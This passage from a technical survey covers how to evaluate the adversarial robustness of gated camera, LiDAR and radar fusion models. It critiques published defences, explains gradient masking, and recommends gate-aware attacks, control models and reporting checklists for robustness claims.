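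Ten steps is still a short attack. In Räber and colleagues' tests of image-compression defences, most of the robustness left after ten steps disappeared in longer runs. An evaluator should also check whether the gate's softmax has saturated, since a gate that is right 98% of the time may be confident enough to saturate it.

The attack maximised only the task loss, which is a consistent objective, but a ten-step search may miss a more elaborate strategy. For example, a camera attack could make the gate wrongly identify the LiDAR as the corrupted sensor, so that the model relies on $z_{-\text{lidar}}$, which combines the attacked camera with a single clean stream. An evaluator could search for this case by raising the task loss while keeping $o_{\text{lidar}}$ the largest of the four probabilities, and do the same for $o_{\text{stereo}}$ and $o_{\text{none}}$. The operation that leaves out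 the camera needs no search because it uses only clean streams.

The encoders have no defence of their own, so if an attack got past the gate, the model would probably be about as fragile as one that fuses by plain concatenation. Yang and colleagues also tested the gate with the same kind of attack it was trained on. Bai and colleagues' CIFAR-100 gate looked much stronger against its training attack than against AutoAttack.

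A further problem is that different streams can depend on the same sensor. On KITTI, the camera image and the stereo depth map both come from cameras. On EPIC-Kitchens, the motion stream comes from the same video as the picture. An attacker who tampered with the camera could therefore corrupt two of the three streams, and the clean stream might then appear to be the inconsistent one. The published attack changes one stream and holds the rest fixed, which is easier to defend against. Yang and colleagues list attacks on several streams and physically realisable attacks as future work.

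Nobody appears to have published an independent re-evaluation of this defence, so the 85.1 figure still comes from a single short attack and is only an upper bound on robustness. The 28-point lead over the ordinary gate is encouraging because both models faced the same test, but stronger attacks have reversed such rankings before.

### MoME's routing

Park and colleagues tested MoME only under sensor failures and difficult weather or lighting, not against an adversary, and they make no claim about attacks. Their design is still relevant because it contains a true hard gate, and their data show when that gate acts.

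MoME's gate chooses a decoder for each candidate object, or query, using small windows of LiDAR and camera features around the query's position. In the published equations, the gate's probability only picks the decoder and never multiplies its output, so an attack on the detection loss would get no gradient through the choice. Training does not need that gradient because the gate learns from separate labels that record which sensor the designers removed.

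The next table shows the share of queries that went to each decoder.

| Condition | Both sensors | LiDAR only | Camera only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| LiDAR missing | 8% | 0% | 92% |
| Camera missing | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Mud on the lens | 81% | 15% | 4% |
| Fog | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Snow | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Sun glare | 94% | 0% | 6% |

MoME's gate responds strongly when a sensor disappears, the only fault included in its training. In fog, snow and glare, its choices are almost the same as on clean data. MoME beat the ungated model it builds on by 0.9 to 1.6 mAP in these conditions, but it is very unlikely that this gain came from the gate avoiding the worse sensor.

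A subtle camera attack looks much more like glare than like a missing camera, so the gate would probably leave most queries with the decoder that uses both sensors. If so, ordinary PGD would have a gradient to follow and might do severe damage without being adapted to the gate. The hard gate would mislead an evaluator only where queries moved to the LiDAR decoder, which passes no gradient to the camera. Recording the share of queries sent to each decoder during an attack would show whether this happens.

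### Soft gates that cannot shut a stream out

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *AG-Fusion*, describe a camera-LiDAR detector for excavators, where dust, glare and moving machinery often hide parts of the scene. A sigmoid gate sets a weight for each position on the bird's-eye-view map. It mixes two features, each of which already combines information from both sensors. After the gate, the model adds the original features back:

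$$Y = \mathrm{ReLU}(F_{\text{out}} + F_{\text{cam}} + F_{\text{lidar}}).$$

The last two terms are not gated, so a corrupted camera feature still enters the sum at full strength, whatever the gate's weight. Liu and colleagues included these terms to stabilise training and preserve each sensor's information. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it means the gate cannot exclude an attacked stream.

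The tests used KITTI and 500 excavator scenes, without simulated faults or an adversary. On the hardest target, the excavator's bucket, average precision rose from 52.6 with an ungated fusion layer to 77.5 with the gate. With the gate fixed at 0.3, average precision was 67.5, so about 60% of the improvement did not depend on the gate adapting to its input.

The detector in *Weather-Conditioned Branch Routing for Robust LiDAR-Radar 3D Object Detection* (Li, Li et al., 2026) has three branches: LiDAR only, radar only and a fusion of the two. A softmax gives each branch a weight $w$, which the detector then rescales to $0.7w + 0.1$, so every branch gets between 10% and 80%. The fused branch starts from LiDAR features, so LiDAR reaches the output through two branches, whose combined weight is always at least 20%.

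In practice, the combined weight of the two branches that use LiDAR is much higher. In one normal-weather example, the LiDAR-only branch had a weight of 37.9% and the fused branch 49.5%, for a total of 87.4%. In a heavy-snow example, the weights were 17.3% and 62.1%, for a total of 79.4%. Li and colleagues correctly describe the snow case as suppressing the LiDAR-only branch, but the total fell by only 8 percentage points.

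The evaluation tested the detector on real driving data in seven kinds of weather, but not against an adversary. On this data, routing raised average precision for 3D boxes at the stricter overlap threshold from 22.0 with the fused branch alone to 43.5 with all three branches.

The design would make an unusually clean test of a gate, because the camera supplies no features for detection. It only helps determine the weather, which affects the branch weights and a second gate inside the fused branch. An attacker who controls the camera can therefore do harm only by misleading the gates. An evaluator could first try a range of branch weights by hand on clean data. If the detector finds the car at every setting, an attack that changes only the branch weights is unlikely to make it miss the car, and the search can focus on the second gate.

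None of these designs justifies treating a gate's weight as a measure of safety. *Robust Cross-Modal Foundation Model Perception for Underwater Robots under Degraded Visual Conditions* (2026), which fuses a camera with sonar through a softmax gate, warns against reading the weights as calibrated probabilities that a sensor is reliable. The weights describe only how the model mixes two features.

### Adversarial tests that did not target the gate

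Zhou and colleagues tested five camera-radar models, two for object detection and three for estimating depth. They applied eight changes to the camera image: three kinds of ordinary blur, four kinds of motion blur and the distortion from an extra lens. They also changed the radar data by shifting the measured depths, adding false points or removing real ones. They call these black-box attacks, and some correspond to known physical attacks, such as using sound to shake a camera's stabiliser. However, they did not search for the version of each change that would do the most damage to a given model, so the results are closer to a stress test than to a measure of the worst case.

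One of the five, a depth model called Cam&mmWave, combines image and radar features through a gate. Strong Gaussian blur raised its average depth error from 2.04 to 10.53. Under the same blur, the error of DORN, a depth model that combines the two without a gate, rose from 2.38 to 4.68. Under strong vertical motion blur, the two models had nearly equal errors of 10.42 and 10.33. The gate clearly did not prevent large errors, but the comparison does not prove that it made them worse, because the models differ in other ways. Radar is also too sparse to replace a camera in estimating depth across a whole image, so even a perfect gate might not have helped much.

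The radar changes did far less damage. Removing 70% of the radar points raised Cam&mmWave's error only from 2.04 to 2.09. Zhou and colleagues attribute such results partly to filters and confidence weights that discard odd radar points, and partly to the models' heavy reliance on the camera. The second reason has nothing to do with robustness, since almost any radar attack will have little effect on a model that barely uses radar. The filters and weights remain untested against an attacker who places false points where the camera already suggests an object, so that the points pass the filter.

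Zhou and colleagues propose a gate that uses each sensor's uncertainty and the disagreement between sensors, with a fallback to a single sensor when another becomes unusable. They did not build or test it. They point out that an attacked sensor's output can be wrong while its confidence remains high, which would defeat a gate based on uncertainty alone.

In *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation*, Pavlitska, Eisen and Zöllner (2024) ran gradient attacks on gated models that label every pixel of a road scene. In these models, a softmax gate combines two networks, one trained on city streets and one on highways. Both networks read the same camera image, so this is not sensor fusion, but the test is relevant because the attacks had white-box access to a soft gate. The table shows the mean overlap between predicted and correct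 labels, on a scale of 0 to 100, for one family of networks.

| Model | Clean | One-step attack | PGD, 10 steps | One pattern for all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 39.4 | 8.3 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Average of two networks | 34.2 | 7.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Best gated model | 44.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 | 1.1 |

Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that gated models are more robust in most cases. The ranking supports this for the first two attacks, but every model scored below 3 under PGD, so in practice all of them failed. The gated model's lead over the single network shrank from 4.7 points to 1.7 when the attack went from one step to ten, and the gated model did worse than the single network when the same noise pattern was applied to all images. The models had not been trained to resist attacks, and the result suggests that a soft gate alone provides very little resistance.

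Some newer defences adjust their weights using an estimate of how badly an attacker has disturbed the input. *Semantic Feature Purification for Adversarially-Aware RGB-T Tracking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents one called SFPT, which follows an object through paired colour and thermal video and uses a text description of the object to clean up the visual features. The abstract describes reweighting across sensors, but in the printed equations the sigmoid weights balance visual features against text-guided ones, after the model has merged the colour and thermal input. As written, this mechanism cannot turn off the colour camera and keep the thermal one.

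SFPT's main claim is that it tracks about as well under perturbations of up to 4/255 as the original tracker does on clean video. In the main results table, its success rate on LasHeR, a tracking benchmark, is 55.0 with both input images perturbed, compared with 55.1 for the original tracker without an attack. A second table, which breaks the results down by type of perturbation, lists the same 55.0 under Gaussian noise. The two tables also match on two other benchmarks, so this part of the claim seems to be based on tests with random noise.

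Under PGD with the same budget, SFPT's success rate on LasHeR was 30.2, better than the original tracker's 21.3 but far below its unattacked score. The paper does not give the number of PGD steps or state whether the attack differentiated through the defence. It also does not report separate attacks on the colour and thermal streams, so it does not show how SFPT performs when only one is attacked.

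Attacks designed around a fusion gate appear to be missing from the literature, including work published in 2026. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists attacks on camera-LiDAR detectors that use specially shaped objects, false LiDAR returns or mismatched sensor timing. These attacks exploit the way fusion lines up its inputs. They could still defeat a gated model, but an evaluator would first have to adapt them to the gate.

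### What a gate-aware test of a detector needs

A detector has other hard steps besides its gate. Smoothing the gate with BPDA, or fixing its choice and attacking each branch, removes only the gate's hard step.

LiDAR and radar encoders often begin with voxelisation, which sorts points into small boxes called voxels. Li and colleagues use voxels 0.4 metres wide. If a point lies 0.39 metres into its voxel, moving it 2 centimetres further puts it in the next one, and the features of both voxels change abruptly. Backpropagation treats each point's voxel as fixed, so the gradient does not reflect this change. It also provides no gradient for adding a point to an empty voxel, because efficient code skips empty voxels. An evaluator can spread each point smoothly over neighbouring voxels on the backward pass, or search over added and removed points by comparing the model's outputs.

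Soft-gated models can also contain hard selections. In Li and colleagues' fused branch, each LiDAR voxel collects information from its 64 nearest radar voxels in the first layer, 32 in the second and 16 in the third. This is a top-k rule based on distance, so moving a radar point can change which voxels are selected, even though the gate above this step is smooth.

An attack on a detector with per-query gates, such as MoME, should minimize the highest confidence among all the queries that could report the target object, and it must track which decoder each of those queries uses. Suppose one query reports a car with a confidence of 0.9 and its neighbour reports the same car with 0.3. If an attack lowers the first to 0.1 but the second rises to 0.7, the detector still reports the car with a confidence of 0.7.

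The detector's training loss can hide this problem. Detectors like MoME match each real object to one query before computing the loss, and repeat the matching whenever the outputs change. The matching has no useful derivative, and it can change during an attack, so the gradient at one step may be for a different query than at the step before.

The training loss that Yang and colleagues attacked on KITTI also adds together errors in object confidence, class and box position. An attack can raise this loss by shifting many boxes slightly, without pushing any car below the 70% overlap required for a correct detection. Average precision makes this harder to notice because it pools the whole dataset into one number. To test whether an attacker can hide a car, an evaluator should attack each car separately and report the share of cars still detected.

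The attack budget must also describe changes that an attacker could make. Yang and colleagues' LiDAR attack alters every pixel of a depth image independently, after software has filled the image's gaps and smoothed it. Laser pulses could not produce most of the resulting images. The budget also excludes large local changes that LiDAR spoofing can create, such as a false object close to the car. A more realistic budget would limit how many points the attacker can add, remove or move, and where.

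For cameras, the set might consist of printed patches, lens distortions or motion blur, with PGD or another search method choosing the details. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attack camera-LiDAR detectors through the camera alone, which fits the single-source model. Physical objects often do not fit that model. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes 3D-printed objects that fooled the camera and the LiDAR together. A gate that closes when sensors disagree will not be triggered if both are wrong in the same way, so an evaluator should either include such objects or state that the robustness claim excludes them.

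If the attacker can reach more than one stream, the evaluator also has to decide how to divide the budget among them. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimates each stream's vulnerability by multiplying the size of its feature by the size of the loss gradient with respect to that feature. Attacks that shifted more of the budget to the most vulnerable streams were stronger than attacks that divided it equally. The models tested did not use a hard gate to drop streams. With such a gate, a dropped stream can have a gradient of zero, and the estimate would then rank it as the least vulnerable even if a small change would bring it back. The evaluator should therefore compute the estimate separately for each choice the gate can make.

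## Checking whether a reported robustness figure is inflated

Nobody appears to have published an attack designed around a fusion gate, so anyone judging a gated defence usually has only its designers' results table. A careful reader can often spot a weak attack from that table alone.

Carlini and colleagues put many of the standard checks into a checklist, but warn that a useless defence could satisfy every item and that some of the strongest known defences don't. Failing a check is good evidence that the attack is weak, but passing it rules out only one explanation for a high figure.

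### Undefended models

The table should include an undefended control model tested with the same attack code and budget. Its accuracy should fall to nearly 0%. If it doesn't, the attack may be too weak for the defended model's accuracy to be informative. When Pintor and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network's accuracy fell to 0%, while an adversarially trained network kept 48%.

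For gated fusion, the most useful control keeps the encoders and the detection head but fixes the gate's weights. If that model also looks robust, the gate is not the reason. Yang and colleagues' random gate served this purpose, and their attack reduced its precision to between 1 and 18.

An attack that brings the control to 0% can still fail against the gated model. In the toy model without a gate, PGD with a step of 0.9 makes the car vanish at $d = 2.7$. With a hard gate whose threshold is 2.6, the same attack misses the vulnerable interval and stalls.

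The reader should also compare each of the other baselines with the figure in its own paper, because a badly trained baseline makes a defence look better. Carlini found that the Sabre paper reported about 30% accuracy for adversarial training on MNIST, under a budget where the correct figure is about 90%.

### More steps and larger budgets

An iterated attack can do everything a single-step attack can, so with the same budget it should leave accuracy lower. On a speech dataset, Sabre's designers reported 83.57% accuracy with no attack, 91.21% under a single-step attack and 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. Accuracy that rises under attack means the attack is stepping in the wrong direction. When Carlini saw the same pattern in a later release of the code, he reversed the sign of the step, and accuracy fell to 4%.

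A larger budget should never make an attack less successful, but with a gate it easily can. In the hard-gated toy model, a single step that uses the whole budget succeeds with a budget of 2.3 and fails with a budget of 4, because the bigger change shuts the gate.

Adding steps and restarts should eventually stop raising an attack's success rate. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of iterations and checking that the success rate stays the same. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, white-box attacks on images generally converge within 100 to 1,000 iterations, although the attack on one defence needed a million.

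*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* shows how much a more thorough search alone can lower a robustness figure. The designers of one ensemble had reported 48.4% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.01.

| Change to the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48% |
| Step size tripled | 26% |
| 50 iterations | 20% |
| 250 iterations | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
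| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| That attack repeated | 0% |

The other attack starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves towards the original along the edge of the misclassified region. The images that survived PGD were difficult for PGD to attack but not robust.

A robustness figure that has stopped falling with more attack iterations may still be too high. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven step sizes. The runs tended to level off too early at every step size, and AutoPGD reached higher losses.

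### Unlimited budgets

If an attacker can change an image without limit, they can replace it with one from another class, so an ordinary classifier's accuracy must fall to 0%. Even if each pixel can change by only half its range, the attacker can turn every image the same grey, so the classifier can do no better than chance. Sabre's designers reported about 93% accuracy at that limit, which is impossible.

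This check needs adjusting for single-source attacks. An attacker with complete control of the camera still cannot change the LiDAR, so the model may still be correct after the gate drops the camera. For example, the toy model with a threshold of 1.9 detects the car no matter how large $d$ becomes.

If an attack can turn every camera image the same grey, the camera carries no information, so accuracy under attack cannot exceed what the best possible model could achieve with the other sensors. A figure above that ceiling is wrong, but one between 0% and the ceiling may be correct. To test the attack code itself, the evaluator can let it change every sensor stream without limit, which should reduce accuracy to 0%.

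### Black-box attacks and loss plots

A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack, so a black-box attack that does more damage than the gradient attacks is a strong sign of gradient masking. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) reports one model without this sign and one with it. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 image classifier kept 42% accuracy under ordinary PGD and 53% under a black-box version that estimated gradients from the model's outputs. Another model kept 92.4% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks, but only 41.0% with the query-only Square attack added.

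RobustBench now marks an entry as potentially flawed if the model's accuracy is lower under Square, a black-box attack, than under the gradient attacks. Average accuracy can hide the problem, so Carlini and colleagues recommend examining the individual images on which only the black-box attack succeeds. If accuracy is lower under the gradient attacks, as expected, the figure may still be inflated, because the black-box attack may have had too few queries or failed because of randomness in the model.

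An evaluator who has the model can also check by plotting its loss. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* plotted the CrossMax defence's loss over a plane in the input space, with one axis pointing towards an adversarial image and the other at right angles to it. The surface was full of spikes. Switching off the model's randomness made it much smoother but left a large dip where a gradient search could get stuck.

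For a gated model, it helps to plot the loss along the line from the clean input to an attacked one and mark the gate's choice at each point. If the loss jumps where the choice changes, the attack needs one of the methods for hard gates. A smooth plot is weak evidence that there are no such jumps, because one line or slice covers almost none of the inputs within the attack budget.

### Planting an adversarial example

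All these checks look for symptoms. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack directly by giving it a problem that has a known solution. For each clean image, the test has four steps:

1. Pick random points well inside the attack budget and other points on its edge.
2. Run them all through the defended model, stopping before the last layer, and save the features.
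3. Train a new last layer to separate the features of the inner points from those of the edge points. If it can't do so perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack from the clean image and see whether it finds an input that the new model labels as an edge point.

The edge points are valid solutions, so an attack that finds no solution is too weak. To pass, the attack must succeed on at least 95% of images. The evaluator also tries about as many random points as the attack makes queries, because the test is a poor measure of the attack's strength if random guessing does nearly as well.

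The test would have flagged the original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences, all of which later proved much weaker than claimed. One had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but the attack used to evaluate it found the planted examples only 4% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the code let the model's batch normalisation statistics, which are used to rescale its internal values, change during the attack. They froze the statistics and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack then passed the test perfectly and reduced robust accuracy to 1% or less. The original attack on the CrossMax defence also failed the test, scoring 60%.

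The designer can make the test harder by moving the new layer's boundary closer to the edge points. On one defence, this lowered the test scores of two weak attacks, while a stronger attack still scored 100%. Against the defence itself, robust accuracy was 32.32% and 8.16% under the weak attacks and 0.71% under the stronger one. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version of the test and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. If the attack doesn't reach that rate on any version, it has failed the test.

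Two flawed evaluations still passed the test. In one, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. In the other, the attack pushed each image away from the model's predicted label instead of the true one, which sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't catch that bug because the rebuilt model makes no mistakes on clean images. Conversely, four of the improved attacks failed the test even though they broke or badly weakened the defences.

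An attack on a defence with a detector needs two tests. The first plants examples that the detector accepts. The second plants examples that the detector flags and reverses the attack's goal, so the attack must find inputs that get flagged. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one test by luck but is unlikely to pass both. For one detector with a reported robust accuracy of 99%, the original attack scored 26% and 63% on the two tests. An attack that targeted both the classifier and the detector scored 99% and lowered robust accuracy to below 12%.

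The same pair of tests should work for a gate, although Zimmermann and colleagues did not try this. One test would plant examples where the gate keeps the attacked stream, and the other where the gate drops it. If the gate keeps the stream at every inner point, an attack can solve the second test only by making the gate drop it, which an attack with no gradient through the gate would do only by accident. The gate may also keep the stream at every random edge point, so the evaluator might first have to attack the gate's score to find edge points where it drops the stream.

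### Six indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues automate part of this work with six warnings that their software computes while an attack runs. The table shows when each warning appears and whether it would appear for the hard-gated toy model with a threshold of 2.6 under a 50-step PGD attack with a step size of 0.9.

| Indicator | Warns when | Toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient at the clean input is zero or causes an error | No |
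| Unstable predictions | The loss varies sharply very close to the clean input | No |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial input and then discarded it | No |
| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss was still improving in the last ten steps | No |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a stand-in model but not the real one | Does not apply |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no budget | Yes |

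The first four miss the stall because the gate is open at the clean input and PGD then stops changing. The last one detects it, but would give the same warning at a threshold of 1.9, where the model really is robust. For a gated model, the evaluator should check for zero gradients at every step, not only the first. This check also gives a warning at both thresholds, but it correctly identifies an attack that can't distinguish the two models. Attacking each branch separately can distinguish them.

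The indicators have a better record on other defences. One defence compressed images as JPEGs before classifying them. Its designers attacked the classifier without the compression, then tested the resulting images on the full defence. Accuracy was 74%, and the transfer warning appeared on 78% of images. When the attack used a smooth approximation of the compression, accuracy fell to 1%. Pintor and colleagues also ran AutoPGD on six other published defences and got the unconstrained-attack warning for all six, on two to ten of the ten images they tried. The warning doesn't measure how far a robustness figure would fall under a better attack, and they caution that a run without warnings does not prove robustness.

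### Working through one table: "Divided We Fall"

*Divided We Fall*, the soft-gated defence from December 2025, is a good exercise because it explicitly argues that gradient masking has been ruled out. The model combines nine ResNet-18 classifiers, one initially trained on clean images, four on single-step attacks and four on PGD. A softmax gate weights their class scores based on the image, and the gate and classifiers are then trained together.

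The table gives some of the published CIFAR-10 results. The single-step budget is 0.03 and the PGD budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. SoE and ADVMoE are earlier mixture-of-experts defences with hard gates.

| Model | Clean | Single-step | PGD, 50 steps | PGD, 100 steps, 3 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 95.29% | 46.01% | 45.45% | 44.86% |
| ResNet-18, undefended | 92.35% | 40.97% | 36.95% | 37.07% |
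| ResNet-18, trained on PGD | 87.99% | 41.46% | 58.26% | 58.05% |
| SoE | 81.69% | 60.27% | 62.31% | 62.03% |
| ADVMoE | 88.27% | 40.88% | 44.01% | 42.47% |
| Divided We Fall | 91.19% | 74.76% | 64.37% | 64.2% |

The conclusions that follow are inferences from these numbers and from other papers, not findings that any of the papers state.

The attack in *Divided We Fall* fails the control, because all eight undefended networks in the full table keep between 37% and 47% accuracy after 50 steps of PGD. Chen and colleagues measured 0% for their undefended mixture-of-experts model under a 50-step attack, and Boytsov and colleagues measured 0% for an undefended ResNet-18 with 50 steps and five restarts. The attack in *Divided We Fall* therefore probably misses adversarial examples for more than a third of the test images, even on undefended networks.

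The figures also fail the comparison between single-step and iterated attacks. The PGD-trained ResNet-18 keeps 41.46% accuracy under a single-step attack and 58.26% under 50-step PGD, although PGD has the slightly larger budget. If both budgets are measured on the same scale, any perturbation that succeeds in the single-step attack is also allowed under PGD, so this model's true robust accuracy is at most 41.46% and the PGD figure is at least 16.8 points too high. ADVMoE and SoE show smaller reversals.

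Adding attack steps and restarts barely changes the defence's robustness figure. This is less reassuring than usual because the undefended ResNet-50 levels off in the same way, at about 45%, when its true figure is almost certainly near zero.

On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, ADVMoE's accuracy falls from 47.22% at 10 attack steps to 42.68% at 50, and then to 8.13% at 100 steps with three restarts. The 50-step figure was at least 34 points too high. A separate 100-step run with no reported restarts gives 8.33%, so restarts alone do not explain the fall. A hard gate could have stalled the shorter attack, but accuracy had almost stopped falling by 50 steps, so the runs may also have differed in some unreported way.

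The published numbers are not enough to identify the fault. An evaluator could first check for the batch normalisation bug that Zimmermann and colleagues found elsewhere. Alternatively, the code may have applied the budget after rescaling the pixels. This paper divides by a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the real budget would then be about a fifth of its stated size.

*Divided We Fall* gives three reasons for ruling out gradient masking. First, the attack differentiates through every expert and the gate. This avoids the problem of a frozen gate, but the attack also fails on plain networks with no gate, and a fully differentiable model can still mask its gradients. Second, accuracy falls as the attack gets stronger, but so does the accuracy of the undefended networks in the same table. Third, the model is deterministic, which rules out only masking by randomness.

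The paper also reports 64.32% under an "adaptive" attack, which averages the gradient over the model's randomness, as the attack on CrossMax did. This model has no randomness and the attack takes one draw, so the average is the ordinary gradient and the attack is ordinary 100-step PGD. The paper notes that more draws would give identical results.

A real adaptive attack would target the design, for example by attacking each of the nine classifiers with the gate's weights fixed, or by raising the task loss while pushing weight towards whichever classifier proves weakest. The evaluator should also run Square, a black-box attack, because the paper leaves black-box tests to future work.

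The defence may still be the most robust model in the table. Most of its classifiers started with adversarial training, which does provide robustness, and its accuracy is lower under PGD than under a single-step attack, as expected. But 64% would be close to the 66.6% that Boytsov and colleagues list as the best CIFAR-10 result on RobustBench without extra training data. Supporting a claim that strong requires an attack that can at least defeat an undefended network. Until someone runs one, the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 64%, and subtracting the control's 45% would not give a better estimate.

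The ADVMoE row shows the problem with retrained baselines. Chen and colleagues reported 80.15% clean accuracy and 51.83% under 50-step PGD with ResNet-18. The version in *Divided We Fall* has 88.27% and 44.01%, so it is a noticeably different model, and the gap between the two defences depends partly on how each team trained ADVMoE.

### Why a standard suite is not enough

AutoAttack would have been a better test than the PGD runs in *Divided We Fall*, but a high score under AutoAttack doesn't prove robustness either. Boytsov and colleagues put a small denoising network in front of a classifier and trained only the denoiser, for at most one epoch at a very low learning rate. The trained denoiser barely changes the image and contains no rounding, thresholds or other obvious obstacle to gradients. Combined with an undefended ResNet-18, it kept 88% accuracy under 50-step PGD with five restarts.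 BPDA, using the identity function in place of the denoiser, reduced accuracy to 0%.

They then combined three such models into an ensemble that picks one at random for every prediction or gradient. The next table shows accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images for classifiers adversarially trained with a small budget of 2/255. The attack budget was 8/255.

| Attack | Single model | Random ensemble |
|---|---|---|
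| None | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Square added | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Transfer from the classifier alone | 15.2% | 18.2% |

AutoAttack's version for random models normally contains only gradient attacks, so Boytsov and colleagues added the gradient-free Square attack to strengthen it. The strengthened version still left accuracy at 90.8%, while the adaptive attack reduced it to 18.2%. The adaptive attack ran AutoPGD on the classifier without its denoiser, then tried the resulting images on the full ensemble.

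The denoiser stops the gradient attacks, and the randomness stops Square, which had exposed the single model's weakness. AutoAttack can still succeed when randomness is the only protection. It lowered the accuracy of random ensembles of different architectures without denoisers to between 29% and 47%, whereas ordinary PGD left it at about 65%.

A gate that adds noise to its scores could also combine masked gradients with randomness, so an evaluator should first attack it with the noise switched off. If the attack still fails, something other than randomness is blocking it.

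Pintor and colleagues point out that AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it finds no adversarial one. This is another weakness when the attack targets a smoothed gate. In the toy model, the surrogate with steepness $k = 4$ still detects the car at $d = 2.1$, so AutoAttack would discard that input, which fools the real model, and return the clean one. The evaluator should save the inputs AutoAttack tries and test them on the real model.

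### What an evaluation of a gated defence should report

Robust accuracy should count an input as correct only if the model gets it right under every attack. Suppose two attacks each make the model fail on 40 of 100 inputs. Either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but if they succeed on different inputs, the correct figure is 20%. For a gated model, the attacks should include at least one that follows the gradient of the complete model and one that holds the gate's choice fixed.

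A useful report would include:

- **The threat model:** which stream the attacker controls, the budget, and every attack setting, including steps, step size, restarts and loss.
- **Controls:** results for an undefended model and for the same model with fixed gate weights, using the same attack code.
- **Robust accuracy for each attacked stream:** the worst case on each input, with the number of inputs. With 100 inputs and a figure near 50%, the standard error is five points.
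- **How often the gate switched:** the share of attacks that changed its choice, split by whether the model was fooled, as Chen and colleagues did for their routers. For a soft gate, the attacked stream's weight before and after the attack.
- **Accuracy per branch:** the result of attacking each branch with the gate's choice fixed, and how often the search found an input for which the real gate makes that choice.
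- **Evidence that the attack works:** accuracy plotted against steps and budget, a black-box result, and the planted-example score next to the score for random guessing.
- **Code and trained weights:** the exact versions behind the published figures. When Athalye and colleagues tested the 2018 defences, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them.
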